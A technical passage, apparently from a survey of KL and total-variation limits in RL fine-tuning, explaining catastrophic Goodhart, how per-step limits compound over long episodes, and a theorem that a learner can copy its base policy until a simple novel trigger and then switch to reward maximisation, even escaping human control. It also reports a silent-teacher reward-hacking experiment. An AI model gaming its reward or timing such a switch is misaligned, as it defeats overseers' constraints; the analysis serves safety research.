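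With KL as the distance, such a value existed in 19 of 80 cases, which covered ten training runs in each world and two rules for choosing actions. It existed in none of the cases from two of the worlds, Tomato Watering and Rocks & Diamonds. With the square root of chi-squared divergence, it existed in 23 of 80. These figures come from ranking three finished policies, so they do not establish what a learner trained on the penalised score would have done. They do show that the favourable arithmetic of the assistant example often does not hold, even in very small environments.

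### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The limit of e^(1/λ) on probability ratios assumes a bounded reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what can happen when the reward is unbounded. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and show that the result depends on how often X takes extreme values under β.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example. A normal distribution is light-tailed because its extreme values become rare much faster.

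Suppose that under β the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Its average is then 1.5, and it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A learner that raises that probability to one in 100,000, without changing the relative odds of the outcomes above a million, adds about 15 to its average reward. The KL divergence from β is only about 0.0003 nats, because KL gives little weight to outcomes that stay rare under π.

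Kwa and colleagues prove that the same approach works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. To gain at least g, the learner picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of rewards above t to about g/t. The KL divergence is then roughly (g/t) ln(1/P), where P is the base probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/P) becomes ever smaller relative to t as t grows, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at least g. A KL penalty therefore does not limit the reward, however large λ is. In the exponential formula, Z is infinite for every λ, so no optimal policy exists.

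They then construct a policy with these properties for a language model, where the text determines the reward. If true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, such policies can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero and their true utility is no better than the base policy's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

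"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, which need not involve a disaster. In the numerical example, all but one in 100,000 outputs follow practically the same distribution as before. Whether the rest do any harm depends on what they are. How likely a given KL allows them to become does not depend on the reward's tail. A heavy tail removes any guarantee that a high proxy reward reflects better behaviour.

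If the reward is light-tailed, bounding the KL also bounds the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues also argue that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

That result depends heavily on the error being independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, but is large only for outputs of middling utility (between −1 and 1). Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors. The average utility of outputs above a very high score approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because an output at the top of the middling range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. With either value, selecting for ever higher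 scores does not improve average utility beyond that limit.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score a language model's texts. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are more relevant because a chat model is a much more realistic base policy than one that generates random tokens.

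Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for extreme texts with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens to raise the score. The best text it found had a natural-log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this text one percent of the time would have a KL of about 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Sampling only from the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's texts would give the same KL and raise the average reward far more. The search found nothing close to the enormous rewards at low KL that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

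This evidence has limits, several of which Kwa and colleagues point out. They could search only a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ token sequences. They measured the tail of the reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Optimising against reward models can also reduce true quality even when the tails are light. They attribute this to dependence between error and utility. The near-zero-KL policies in their proofs are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training might never find them.

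They expect more trouble from a cap on KL, or from a penalty that developers keep adjusting to hold KL at a target. In an informal toy model, they suppose that a learner can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks raise the reward while adding little KL. Once hacks supply most of the reward, the learner loses little reward by giving worse ordinary answers, and doing so leaves more KL for hacking. They give no experiment to support this argument.

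A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose rewards for profits and losses are capped, so it would have no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing. A bounded reward is also not enough to make a KL limit safe. The assistant's meter never goes above 1, but at 7.4 nats the assistant still breaks into it half the time.

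A later reply keeps the heavy tails and replaces KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, limit the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The exponential then disappears from the best policy, which becomes

π(x) ∝ β(x) · max(R(x) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

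where α > 1 is the order of the divergence and the budget determines the threshold t. The policy drops every outcome that scores below t and boosts the others by a power of their lead over it. For α = 2, an outcome that leads by twice as much gets twice the boost, whereas under KL the boost grows exponentially with the reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the reward gain finite when the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but the 1/t³ tail of the numerical example does not. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi limits kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did. They artificially added heavy tails to the rewards in one set of experiments because they too observe that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts.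 In the other set, the heavy tails came from token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

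## Does the guarantee hold over long episodes?

The ceilings so far assume a limit on the whole trajectory. Comparing the two policies one step at a time is easier in training, so a developer may limit each step instead. A limit that looks strict at each step can permit almost anything by the end of a long episode.

### How small TV differences add up

Suppose that in every state the TV between π's action probabilities and β's is at most ε. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use a coupling argument to bound the effect over many steps. Imagine running both policies side by side from the same random numbers, arranged so that they pick the same action as often as possible. If the TV between two distributions is ε, such an arrangement can make them agree with probability 1 − ε. Let the environment use the same random numbers in both runs too. The runs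 then stay identical until the first step at which the actions differ, and the probability of reaching step T with no disagreement is at least (1 − ε)^T. An event can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have separated, so

TV over the trajectory ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With a per-step limit of ε = 0.001, the bound on the trajectory TV over 1,000 steps is 0.63. To lower that bound to 0.01, a developer would need a per-step limit of about 0.00001.

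Whether the TV climbs that high depends on how the policies differ. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) compares two pairs of coins, each with a TV of 1/n per flip. In the first pair, one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 1/n. After n flips, their TV is above 0.63. In the second pair, both coins are nearly fair, but one slightly favours heads and the other slightly favours tails. After n flips, their TV is at most 1/√n, which is 0.032 for 1,000 flips. The TV grows faster in the first pair because a single head is enough to identify which coin was flipped, while a small bias in a nearly fair coin takes many flips to distinguish from chance.

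Kontorovich proves that this spread is unavoidable. For independent steps, any upper and lower bounds that use only the per-step TVs must differ by a factor of order √n in the worst case. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) describes the same obstacle, that TV "does not tensorise, even approximately". A developer who knows only the per-step TVs must therefore plan for the worst case. Excluded events produce that worst case, and they often matter most for safety.

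### How KL adds up

KL over a trajectory is exactly the expected sum of the KLs at each step, so a limit of 0.001 nats per step allows at most 1 nat over 1,000 steps. The single-event inequality then caps the probability of an event at 0.095 if its base probability over the whole episode is one in a million. At 10,000 steps, the same per-step limit allows 10 nats and the cap rises to 0.76. By about 13,800 steps the cap reaches 1, so the inequality no longer limits the event's probability.

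β is also more likely to crash in a longer episode. If it crashes with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step, its crash probability is about 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps and 10⁻⁵ over 10,000. Accounting for this increase, the ceiling at 10,000 steps is 0.90.

A learner can get close to such a ceiling without suddenly changing its behaviour. In the 1,000-step case, it could use its 0.001 nats at every step to raise the probability of a crash from 10⁻⁹ to about 1 in 10,500. It would then crash in 9.1 percent of episodes, compared with a ceiling of 9.5 percent.

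Summing a per-step KL limit over the episode and then converting the total to TV gives a much tighter trajectory bound than converting each step first. With a limit of 0.001 nats per step, the total over 1,000 steps is 1 nat, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the trajectory TV to 0.71. Converting first gives a TV of up to 0.022 at each step, and the coupling bound over 1,000 such steps is almost 1. Over T steps, the bound from summing first grows with √T, while the bound from converting first grows in proportion to T until it approaches 1.

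In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this method to compare the model that generated the training text with the model being updated. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a KL of at most 0.0001 nats per token, adding the KLs before converting to TV limits the TV between the two models' distributions over the text before the last token to 0.45. They also keep the coupling bound, because neither method is always better. If π occasionally does something β never does, the KL is infinite and only the coupling bound is informative.

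### Saving a KL budget for one moment

A limit on total KL lets the learner use the whole allowance in a single step. Under a limit of 10 nats over 1,000 steps, an average of 0.01 nats per step, the learner can copy β exactly for 999 steps, which uses no KL, and then take with certainty an action that β would take once in 22,000 times. A hard limit of 0.01 nats at every step would hold the probability of that action at the last step to 0.3 percent.

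The total is also an expectation over trajectories, so a policy can stay within the limit while diverging sharply from β in rare situations. Suppose a warning light comes on in one van journey out of 1,000, however the van is driven. A policy that matches β on all other journeys but diverges from it by 10 nats whenever the light comes on has an expected KL of only 0.01 nats. Yet after a warning, this policy can always make a manoeuvre that β would make once in 22,000 times. Over all journeys, the manoeuvre's probability rises from about 1 in 22 million to 1 in 1,000, close to the most that 0.01 nats allows. The guarantee still holds across all journeys, but it gives almost no assurance about what the van does after a warning.

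Li and colleagues prove the general point with a simple case. Two policies differ by 1 nat of KL in a single context, which arises with probability p, and agree everywhere else. Their total KL is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small while the KL in that context stays at 1 nat. Therefore, no limit on the total KL can bound the KL in the worst context.

The KL limit that Cohen and colleagues analyse closes part of this gap, because it applies to the worst sequence of observations instead of the average one. The warning light is an observation, so its rarity does not allow the learner to deviate more when it comes on. A limit of 0.01 nats would keep the probability of the manoeuvre to at most 0.3 percent even after a warning. The learner can still deviate more in situations that are rare because its own random choices seldom lead to them.

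Trajectory TV has a similar weakness. The previous section described a policy that follows β in nine episodes out of ten and the unconstrained optimum in the tenth. Its trajectory TV is at most 0.1. Once it does something in the tenth episode that β would never do, it can differ completely from β at every later step without increasing its trajectory TV.

### Why the total matters more than the average per token

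KL usually keeps rising if the learner keeps taking actions to which β assigns low probability. But it may stop rising if β starts to predict the new behaviour after seeing it earlier in the episode. Suppose β imitates a teacher in a chat. In 9,999 conversations out of 10,000, β replies normally throughout, and in the remaining one it never says anything. A policy that is always silent has a KL of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, all of it from the first turn. After one silent turn, β also predicts silence with certainty, so further silence adds no KL.

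A total KL of 9.2 nats averages 0.092 nats per turn over 100 turns and 0.00092 over 10,000, although the policy has abandoned normal teaching just as completely in the longer conversation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to count total KL, not KL per token. They prove that a learner can copy β until something unprecedented happens and then switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, adding to the total KL only once. In their language-model experiment, lengthening the conversation without raising the total KL budget did not make the unwanted behaviour less frequent.

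A fixed limit on total KL divergence also restricts harmless improvements, because many of them require a small change at every step. Replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 60 percent of the time adds 0.02 nats per flip, which comes to 13.8 nats after 686 flips. A policy allowed that much divergence could instead make a one-in-a-million event certain. A limit of 1 nat would allow the biased coin for only about 50 flips. Raising the limit in proportion to the episode's length would weaken the protection against rare events as episodes get longer.

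### From probabilities to returns

A return is the total reward over a trajectory. If the return always lies in an interval of length M, then

|E_π[return] − E_β[return]| ≤ M × TV(trajectories)

This bound holds because the expected return equals the bottom of the interval plus the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each value. Exceeding a given value is an event, so its probability differs between the policies by at most the TV. The interval has length M, so the areas differ by at most M times the TV. The same bound applies to any bounded quantity that depends on the trajectory, including true utility or money lost. If a company can lose between $0 and $10 million in an episode, two policies with a trajectory TV of 0.01 differ in expected loss by at most $100,000.

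When each step earns between 0 and 1, M equals T. If Tε is small, the trajectory TV can be nearly Tε, so the bound can be close to T²ε. One factor of T comes from the chance of having departed from β, and the other from the reward that can change as a result. The return can change by only about half as much, T²ε/2, because the two coupled runs earn the same reward until they separate.

The guarantee for trust-region methods has the same squared dependence. Schulman and colleagues estimate a new policy's return from states that the old policy visited. They prove that the true return can fall below this estimate by at most 4Aγα²/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest TV between the two policies in any state and A is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average. With γ = 0.999, which gives an effective episode length of about 1,000 steps, and α = 0.001, the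 bound allows a shortfall of nearly four times A.

Language models usually earn an undiscounted reward for a finished text, so γ is 1 and this bound is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version that replaces 1/(1 − γ) with the text's length. For the 4,096-token case, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the largest possible reward is 1, and they call it vacuous. Their own bounds, with a total KL of 0.01 nats, reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the TVs are also known, but both figures still exceed the largest possible reward.

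All these bounds also compare a policy only with the one just before it, so a limit on each update does not keep the final policy close to the one people trusted. For example, a hundred updates that each raise a coin's probability of heads by 0.001 take it from 0.5 to 0.6. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so the KL from the original coin is then about ten thousand times the KL of the first update.

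### Compounding errors in imitation

Errors in imitation can also grow with T². In behaviour cloning, a developer trains a model on recorded demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that small errors compound because the learned policy influences which states it will face next. If a car drifts onto the verge, for example, its training data may not show how a good driver gets back onto the road. A policy that errs with probability ε per action in the states the demonstrator visits can have a total cost of order T²ε over T steps.

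*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation for the case of a deterministic demonstrator. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if the imitator never recovers, it loses the reward for all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and one unit of reward per step, the expected loss is 4.9 in an episode of 100 steps and 368, about 75 times as much, in an episode of 1,000.

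The growth is slower if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and Bagnell propose training over several rounds of interaction, which reduces the total loss to order Tε in environments where recovery is possible. This helps little with catastrophes, which usually can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that such results also assume the environment restarts, so a failure in one episode doesn't carry over to the next.

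Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that episode length can matter much less than the classical bound suggests. They study an imitator chosen to give the recorded demonstrations the highest possible probability, which is also how developers train language models to predict text. They measure its error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole-trajectory distributions:

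H²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For a deterministic demonstrator and returns between 0 and R, the imitator's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4R × H², with no explicit factor of the episode length T. Ross and Bagnell start from the average error per action, and the chance of at least one error in an episode can be T times larger. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by directly bounding the chance of any error in an episode.

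With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, the shortfall is at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99 percent confidence, the bound is 1.5 percent of R at any episode length. Foster and colleagues found in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game that the shortfall, measured against a fixed reward range, did not grow with longer episodes.

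Episode length can still matter in other ways. If every step earns up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates also grows with T. Demonstrators who vary their actions, as people do, are harder to imitate, and the shortfall can then shrink only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² for any algorithm.

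The result is also less informative about rare events than about average reward. If an episode's return is 1 when it avoids catastrophe and 0 when it doesn't, then imitation in the example above adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, however unlikely the demonstrator was to cause one. The bound covers only the imitator as trained. A reward maximiser that starts from the imitator will search for whichever of the imitator's errors earn the most reward.

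### Close in actions, far apart in states

Suppose a robot walks 1,000 steps along a ledge. At each step, β falls off with probability 1 in 100,000 and π with probability 1 in 1,000. A robot that falls stays at the bottom. At any step, the TV between the two policies' actions is at most 0.001 and the KL is at most about 0.0036 nats. By the end of the walk, β has fallen with probability 0.01 and π with probability 0.63. The KL over the whole trajectory is 2.3 nats, because π spends an average of 632 steps on the ledge, the only place where the policies differ.

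Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in long episodes a small change in the action probabilities at a single state can make undesirable states much more likely. For a large absolute increase in probability, the learner must pass through that state repeatedly, as the robot in effect does on the ledge. By the coupling argument, a state that the learner visits only once can add at most the TV at that state to any event's probability. One visit can still cause a large relative increase, since the event may have had almost no probability before.

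Two policies can also choose very different actions and still end up in the same place. Suppose neither policy ever steps off the ledge, but nine times out of ten β leads with its left foot and π with its right. Both robots move forward at the same speed, so they are always in the same place. The TV between their actions is 0.8 at every step, and over 1,000 steps the KL reaches 1,758 nats.

A trajectory includes every state the robot passes through, so a tight limit on trajectory TV or KL would prevent π from falling so often in the first example. It would also forbid the harmless change of foot in the second. A limit on how often the robot is in each place would allow the change of foot, and falls would still count toward it. The occupancy measure that Laidlaw and colleagues use includes actions as well as states, so the change of foot would still affect it.

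## What if the trusted policy is known only through an imitation of it?

When β is a model trained on people's behaviour, nobody can measure the distance from π to τ directly. The designer has to infer it from the distance between π and β, which the constraint limits, and the distance between β and τ, which training has reduced. This works for total variation but can fail completely for KL.

### Adding the two distances

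For TV, the triangle inequality does the work:

TV(π, τ) ≤ TV(π, β) + TV(β, τ)

If the imitation is within 0.015 of the demonstrators in TV over a whole trajectory and the TV budget is 0.01, no event's probability under π exceeds its probability under τ by more than 0.025. Something the demonstrators would never do therefore has probability at most 0.025 under π. The bound holds however thoroughly the learner searches for flaws in the imitation, because the search can raise an event's probability by no more than the budget.

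The figure of 0.015 comes from the earlier example of Foster, Block and Misra's bound, with 10,000 episodes from a deterministic demonstrator. By the same bound, reducing the imitation error to one in a million would take about 150 million episodes. A much tighter TV budget is therefore of little use until the imitation error is comparably small.

KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that KL(π||β) and KL(τ||β) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(π||τ) is infinite. In the earlier coin example, suppose τ always lands heads and β, an imperfect imitation of τ, lands tails once in a hundred flips, so KL(τ||β) is about 0.01 nats. If the learner π copies β exactly, KL(π||β) is zero and KL(π||τ) is infinite, although the TV between π and τ is only 0.01.

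The infinity overstates the harm in this case, since the learner lands tails no more often than the imitation does. The danger is that a learner with a KL budget can amplify the imitation's error. It can land tails 36 percent of the time with a budget of 1 nat, and every time with 4.6 nats. With a TV budget of 0.01, it can land tails at most 2 percent of the time. A limit on the KL from τ would have kept the probability of tails at zero, but β already gives tails a positive probability.

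### Which KL does training reduce?

Behaviour cloning usually reduces KL(τ||β), as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains. This divergence is an average over what the demonstrators do.

That average is barely affected by the errors that matter here. If τ never causes some disaster and β causes it with probability p, this error adds −ln(1 − p), or about p nats, to KL(τ||β). Suppose better training lowers p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴⁶. The training objective improves by a millionth of a nat per trajectory, which no developer would notice in a test of predictive accuracy. Yet under a 1-nat limit, the same improvement lowers the maximum probability of the disaster from 9.5 percent to 1 percent.

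The average also covers only the states that people demonstrated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, attributes this limitation to every variant of behaviour cloning. An imitator reaches unfamiliar states by accident, but a reward maximiser has a reason to seek them out if the proxy reward is higher there. In those states, β's predictions have little to do with what the demonstrators would have done.

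Pinsker's inequality still recovers something for KL. It converts both divergences to TV, and the TVs then add:

TV(π, τ) ≤ √(KL(π||β)/2) + √(KL(τ||β)/2)

With 0.01 nats for each divergence, the bound is 0.14. Applying the single-event inequality twice can give a tighter bound for a single event A. If τ never produces A, a KL(τ||β) of 0.01 nats implies that β gives A a probability of at most 1 − e^(−0.01), just under 0.01. A policy whose KL divergence from β is at most 0.01 nats can then give A a probability of at most 0.027. This is much lower than 0.14, but a KL limit relative to τ itself would keep the probability at zero.

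Both calculations need KL(τ||β) for the whole trajectory. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures imitation at this level, using KL(expert||imitator) and the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds that KL. The Hellinger distance also obeys a triangle inequality, but using it gives a bound √2 times as large as Pinsker's. A developer who trains on human text cannot work out the trajectory KL from the training loss, because the average log-loss equals KL(τ||β) plus the entropy of the demonstrators' own behaviour, which is unknown. If the KL were 0.001 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a KL of 1 nat, and β could give an event with zero probability under τ a probability of up to 0.63 before any reinforcement learning began.

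### A triangle inequality for Gaussian policies

Assumptions about the form of the distributions can restore a version of the triangle inequality. Many robot controllers draw a continuous action, such as a motor torque, from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove such a result for Gaussians in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. If KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε₁ and KL(N₂||N₃) ≤ ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small, then KL(N₁||N₃) is at most about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), in any number of dimensions. One use they suggest is extending a one-step robustness guarantee to several steps in safe reinforcement learning.

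*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) finds the smallest possible bound, which for small divergences is about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². The square root of the KL therefore approximately satisfies the triangle inequality for nearby Gaussians. If both divergences are 0.01 nats, the older bound is about 0.08 nats and the newer one about 0.04.

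To apply this to π, β and τ in that order, a designer needs a limit on KL(β||τ), but training reduces KL(τ||β). The order hardly matters for Gaussians that are close together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive a formula showing that if the KL divergence is 0.01 nats in one order, it is at most about 0.0115 nats in the other. Gaussians of this kind give every range of actions a probability above zero, so the infinite KL of the coin example cannot arise. A driver who never steers into oncoming traffic gives those actions zero probability and so does not have a Gaussian policy. These results therefore cannot be used to compare a Gaussian controller with that driver.

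### An imitator that considers every program

Proposition 1 shows that a policy can be close to an imitation of the trusted policy without being close to the trusted policy itself. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues identifies a kind of imitator for which this happens systematically, even though the imitator is extremely good by the usual standard.

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose actions, each with a prior weight. After every observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Its prediction, which the paper calls ξ, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that produce probabilities for the next symbol, and a program ℓ bits long has prior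 weight 2^(−ℓ).

The theorem also uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that determines whether a history belongs to the event E.

This imitator does very well by the measure that training uses. If the demonstrators' policy τ corresponds to a program ℓ bits long, then τ is one of the hypotheses in the average, and ξ gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that τ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio τ/ξ therefore never exceeds ℓ ln 2, and neither does KL(τ||ξ), over a lifetime of any length. But the argument requires only that τ have a program, so the same kind of bound holds for any other policy with a short program, unless the demonstrations have already reduced that policy's weight in the average.

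Take the delivery van again. The imitator has watched human drivers for a long time, and none of them has ever delivered to a newly built street. Let E be the first such delivery. The proof then has five steps:

1. Take any program ν that predicts the drivers, and write a second program, ν′. Until E has happened, ν′ does exactly what ν does. Afterwards it searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible expected reward and predicts that policy's actions.
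2. ν′ consists of ν plus a test for E, the reward function, a target for the search and some code to hold these together. If the additions take Δ bits, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions. Every observed action multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes, no matter how many drivers the imitator watches.
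4. The same construction works for every program in the collection. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. From then on, ξ gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the probability ratio is at most Δ ln 2, and so is KL(π||ξ).

Stated exactly, if E happens for the first time at time t, and v is any value below the highest achievable expected utility, there is a policy that achieves more than v from that point and satisfies

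KL(π||ξ) < Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history))

U is the utility function the learner maximises, and d is a constant independent of U, E, the time and the episode length. The last term appears because the search for a good policy needs a number that determines when to stop.

E only triggers the change in behaviour and can itself be harmless, like a delivery to a new street that the human drivers would make without hesitation. The learner need not cause E. It can copy ξ, which adds no KL divergence, until a suitable E occurs, and then switch to maximising the proxy reward. Any harm comes from what it does after the switch. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a learner that could secure the maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If a harmless policy could earn nearly as much, the theorem would still hold, but the switch would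 not have to be dangerous.

Suppose Δ is 40 bits, and that after E the imitator gives the reward-maximising behaviour only the guaranteed probability of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. If the drivers would never behave that way, this error adds about 10⁻¹² nats to KL(τ||ξ). Yet a learner with a KL budget of 28 nats can make that behaviour certain. A learner with a TV budget of 0.001 could raise its probability only to about 0.001. As with any TV limit, though, the added probability would go to the behaviour that maximises the proxy reward.

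The preprint's statement of the theorem contains a unit conversion error. The proof bounds the probability ratio by 2^Δ, which corresponds to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The statement divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives 1.44Δ nats with natural logarithms. The printed inequality is still true, but it is weaker than the one proved because its bound is about twice as large. For 40 bits, it gives 58 nats instead of 28.

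### How many bits does the switch take?

A budget of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, and a budget of 20 nats is 28.9 bits. For the theorem to show that a learner can make the switch within such a budget, everything in Δ has to fit into that many bits.

Some of the terms can be small. If the utility is the sum of the rewards, the program for U is very short, and E can be simple too. The last term can also be small, even though a long history has an extremely small probability, because the search target does not have to be exact. Eight binary digits and an exponent are enough to come within one percent of the best achievable value. For a history with probability around 2^(−1,000,000), writing the exponent takes a little under 30 bits, or less if it has a simple pattern.

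The constant d is harder to dismiss. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, but even 100 characters of code in an ordinary programming language come to 800 bits, or 555 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a learner could make the switch within the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their experiments. It does establish an upper bound on the KL that does not rise with episode length and hardly rises with the amount of training data. The true KL may be well below this bound. For example, a program that predicts people has to predict their planning, so it may already contain planning code that its modified version can reuse.

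### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

More demonstrations improve the imitation in familiar situations. KL(τ||ξ) has a fixed upper bound over the whole lifetime, so the imitator's errors in predicting the demonstrators must eventually become small. In the theorem, however, more data helps only by leaving fewer simple triggers. Once the van has made its first delivery to a new street, that event can no longer separate ν from ν′, and the learner has to wait for another event that has never happened.

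Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues concerns the simplest available trigger, meaning the simplest event that has not happened by time t but will happen later. As t grows, the complexity of this event rises more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The events used in the proof are the arrivals of particular time steps. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a googol", so however long the history is, there is a later time step that is easy to describe.

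That moment could come long after any real machine has stopped running, but a similar argument works on ordinary timescales. There is a power of two between any t and 2t, and to specify 2^j you only need to specify j. The first power of two after a million steps is 2^20, and the first after a trillion steps is 2^40. Writing down 40 takes one or two bits more than writing down 20, so a million times as much experience lengthens the description of this kind of trigger by only about 1 nat.

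Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time even though their developers have enormous datasets. They also ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their past month with the simplest one from their second month of life. The recent event is surely harder to describe, but by much less than the difference in experience would suggest.

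Simple triggers do become rarer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures how novel a moment is by its stopping probability, the chance that a randomly chosen program, reading the history as it unfolds, halts at exactly that moment. When an event E first happens, the stopping probability is at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. The stopping probabilities over a whole history add up to less than 1, so fewer than a million moments can have a stopping probability of at least one in a million. Easily described novelties are therefore a tiny share of the moments in a very long life, but a learner that can wait needs only one of them as a trigger.

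### The silent teacher

Before Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem, researchers had already seen learners earn high proxy reward with poor results at moderate KL. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely matched it on the base policy's outputs. They then optimised the proxy and used the KL from the base policy to measure the amount of optimisation. As Cohen and colleagues summarise the result, real reward was roughly a quadratic function of that amount with a negative leading coefficient, so past some point more optimisation made the real reward worse. Cohen and colleagues offer their theorem as one explanation of why policies with high proxy reward and poor results exist so close to the base policy. Another explanation, described by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, is that the proxy's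 errors depend on true quality.

In the experiment in Cohen and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the learner wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each completed student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens. The base policy was also Mixtral, continuing the teacher's lines. The learner had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and chose at every token what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The researchers trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

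The learner learned to say nothing, rather than to write encouraging things that would get cheerful answers from the student. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges are very short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens. The 20-nat policies also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more. The 10-nat policies did not have enough KL to make that change or to stay silent reliably, but they still used almost all their KL on moving towards silence.

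As in the earlier example of a silent teacher, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. The policy in the proof of the theorem follows the same pattern. It makes one switch that adds a lot of divergence, and its behaviour after that is fairly likely under the imitator. When the researchers retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

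The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The first percentage in each table cell is how often GPT-3.5-turbo chose the less optimised policy. The 95 percent confidence intervals range from ±2.2 to ±5.1 percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy v. 10 nats | 84.7 v. 15.3 | 71.0 v. 29.0 |
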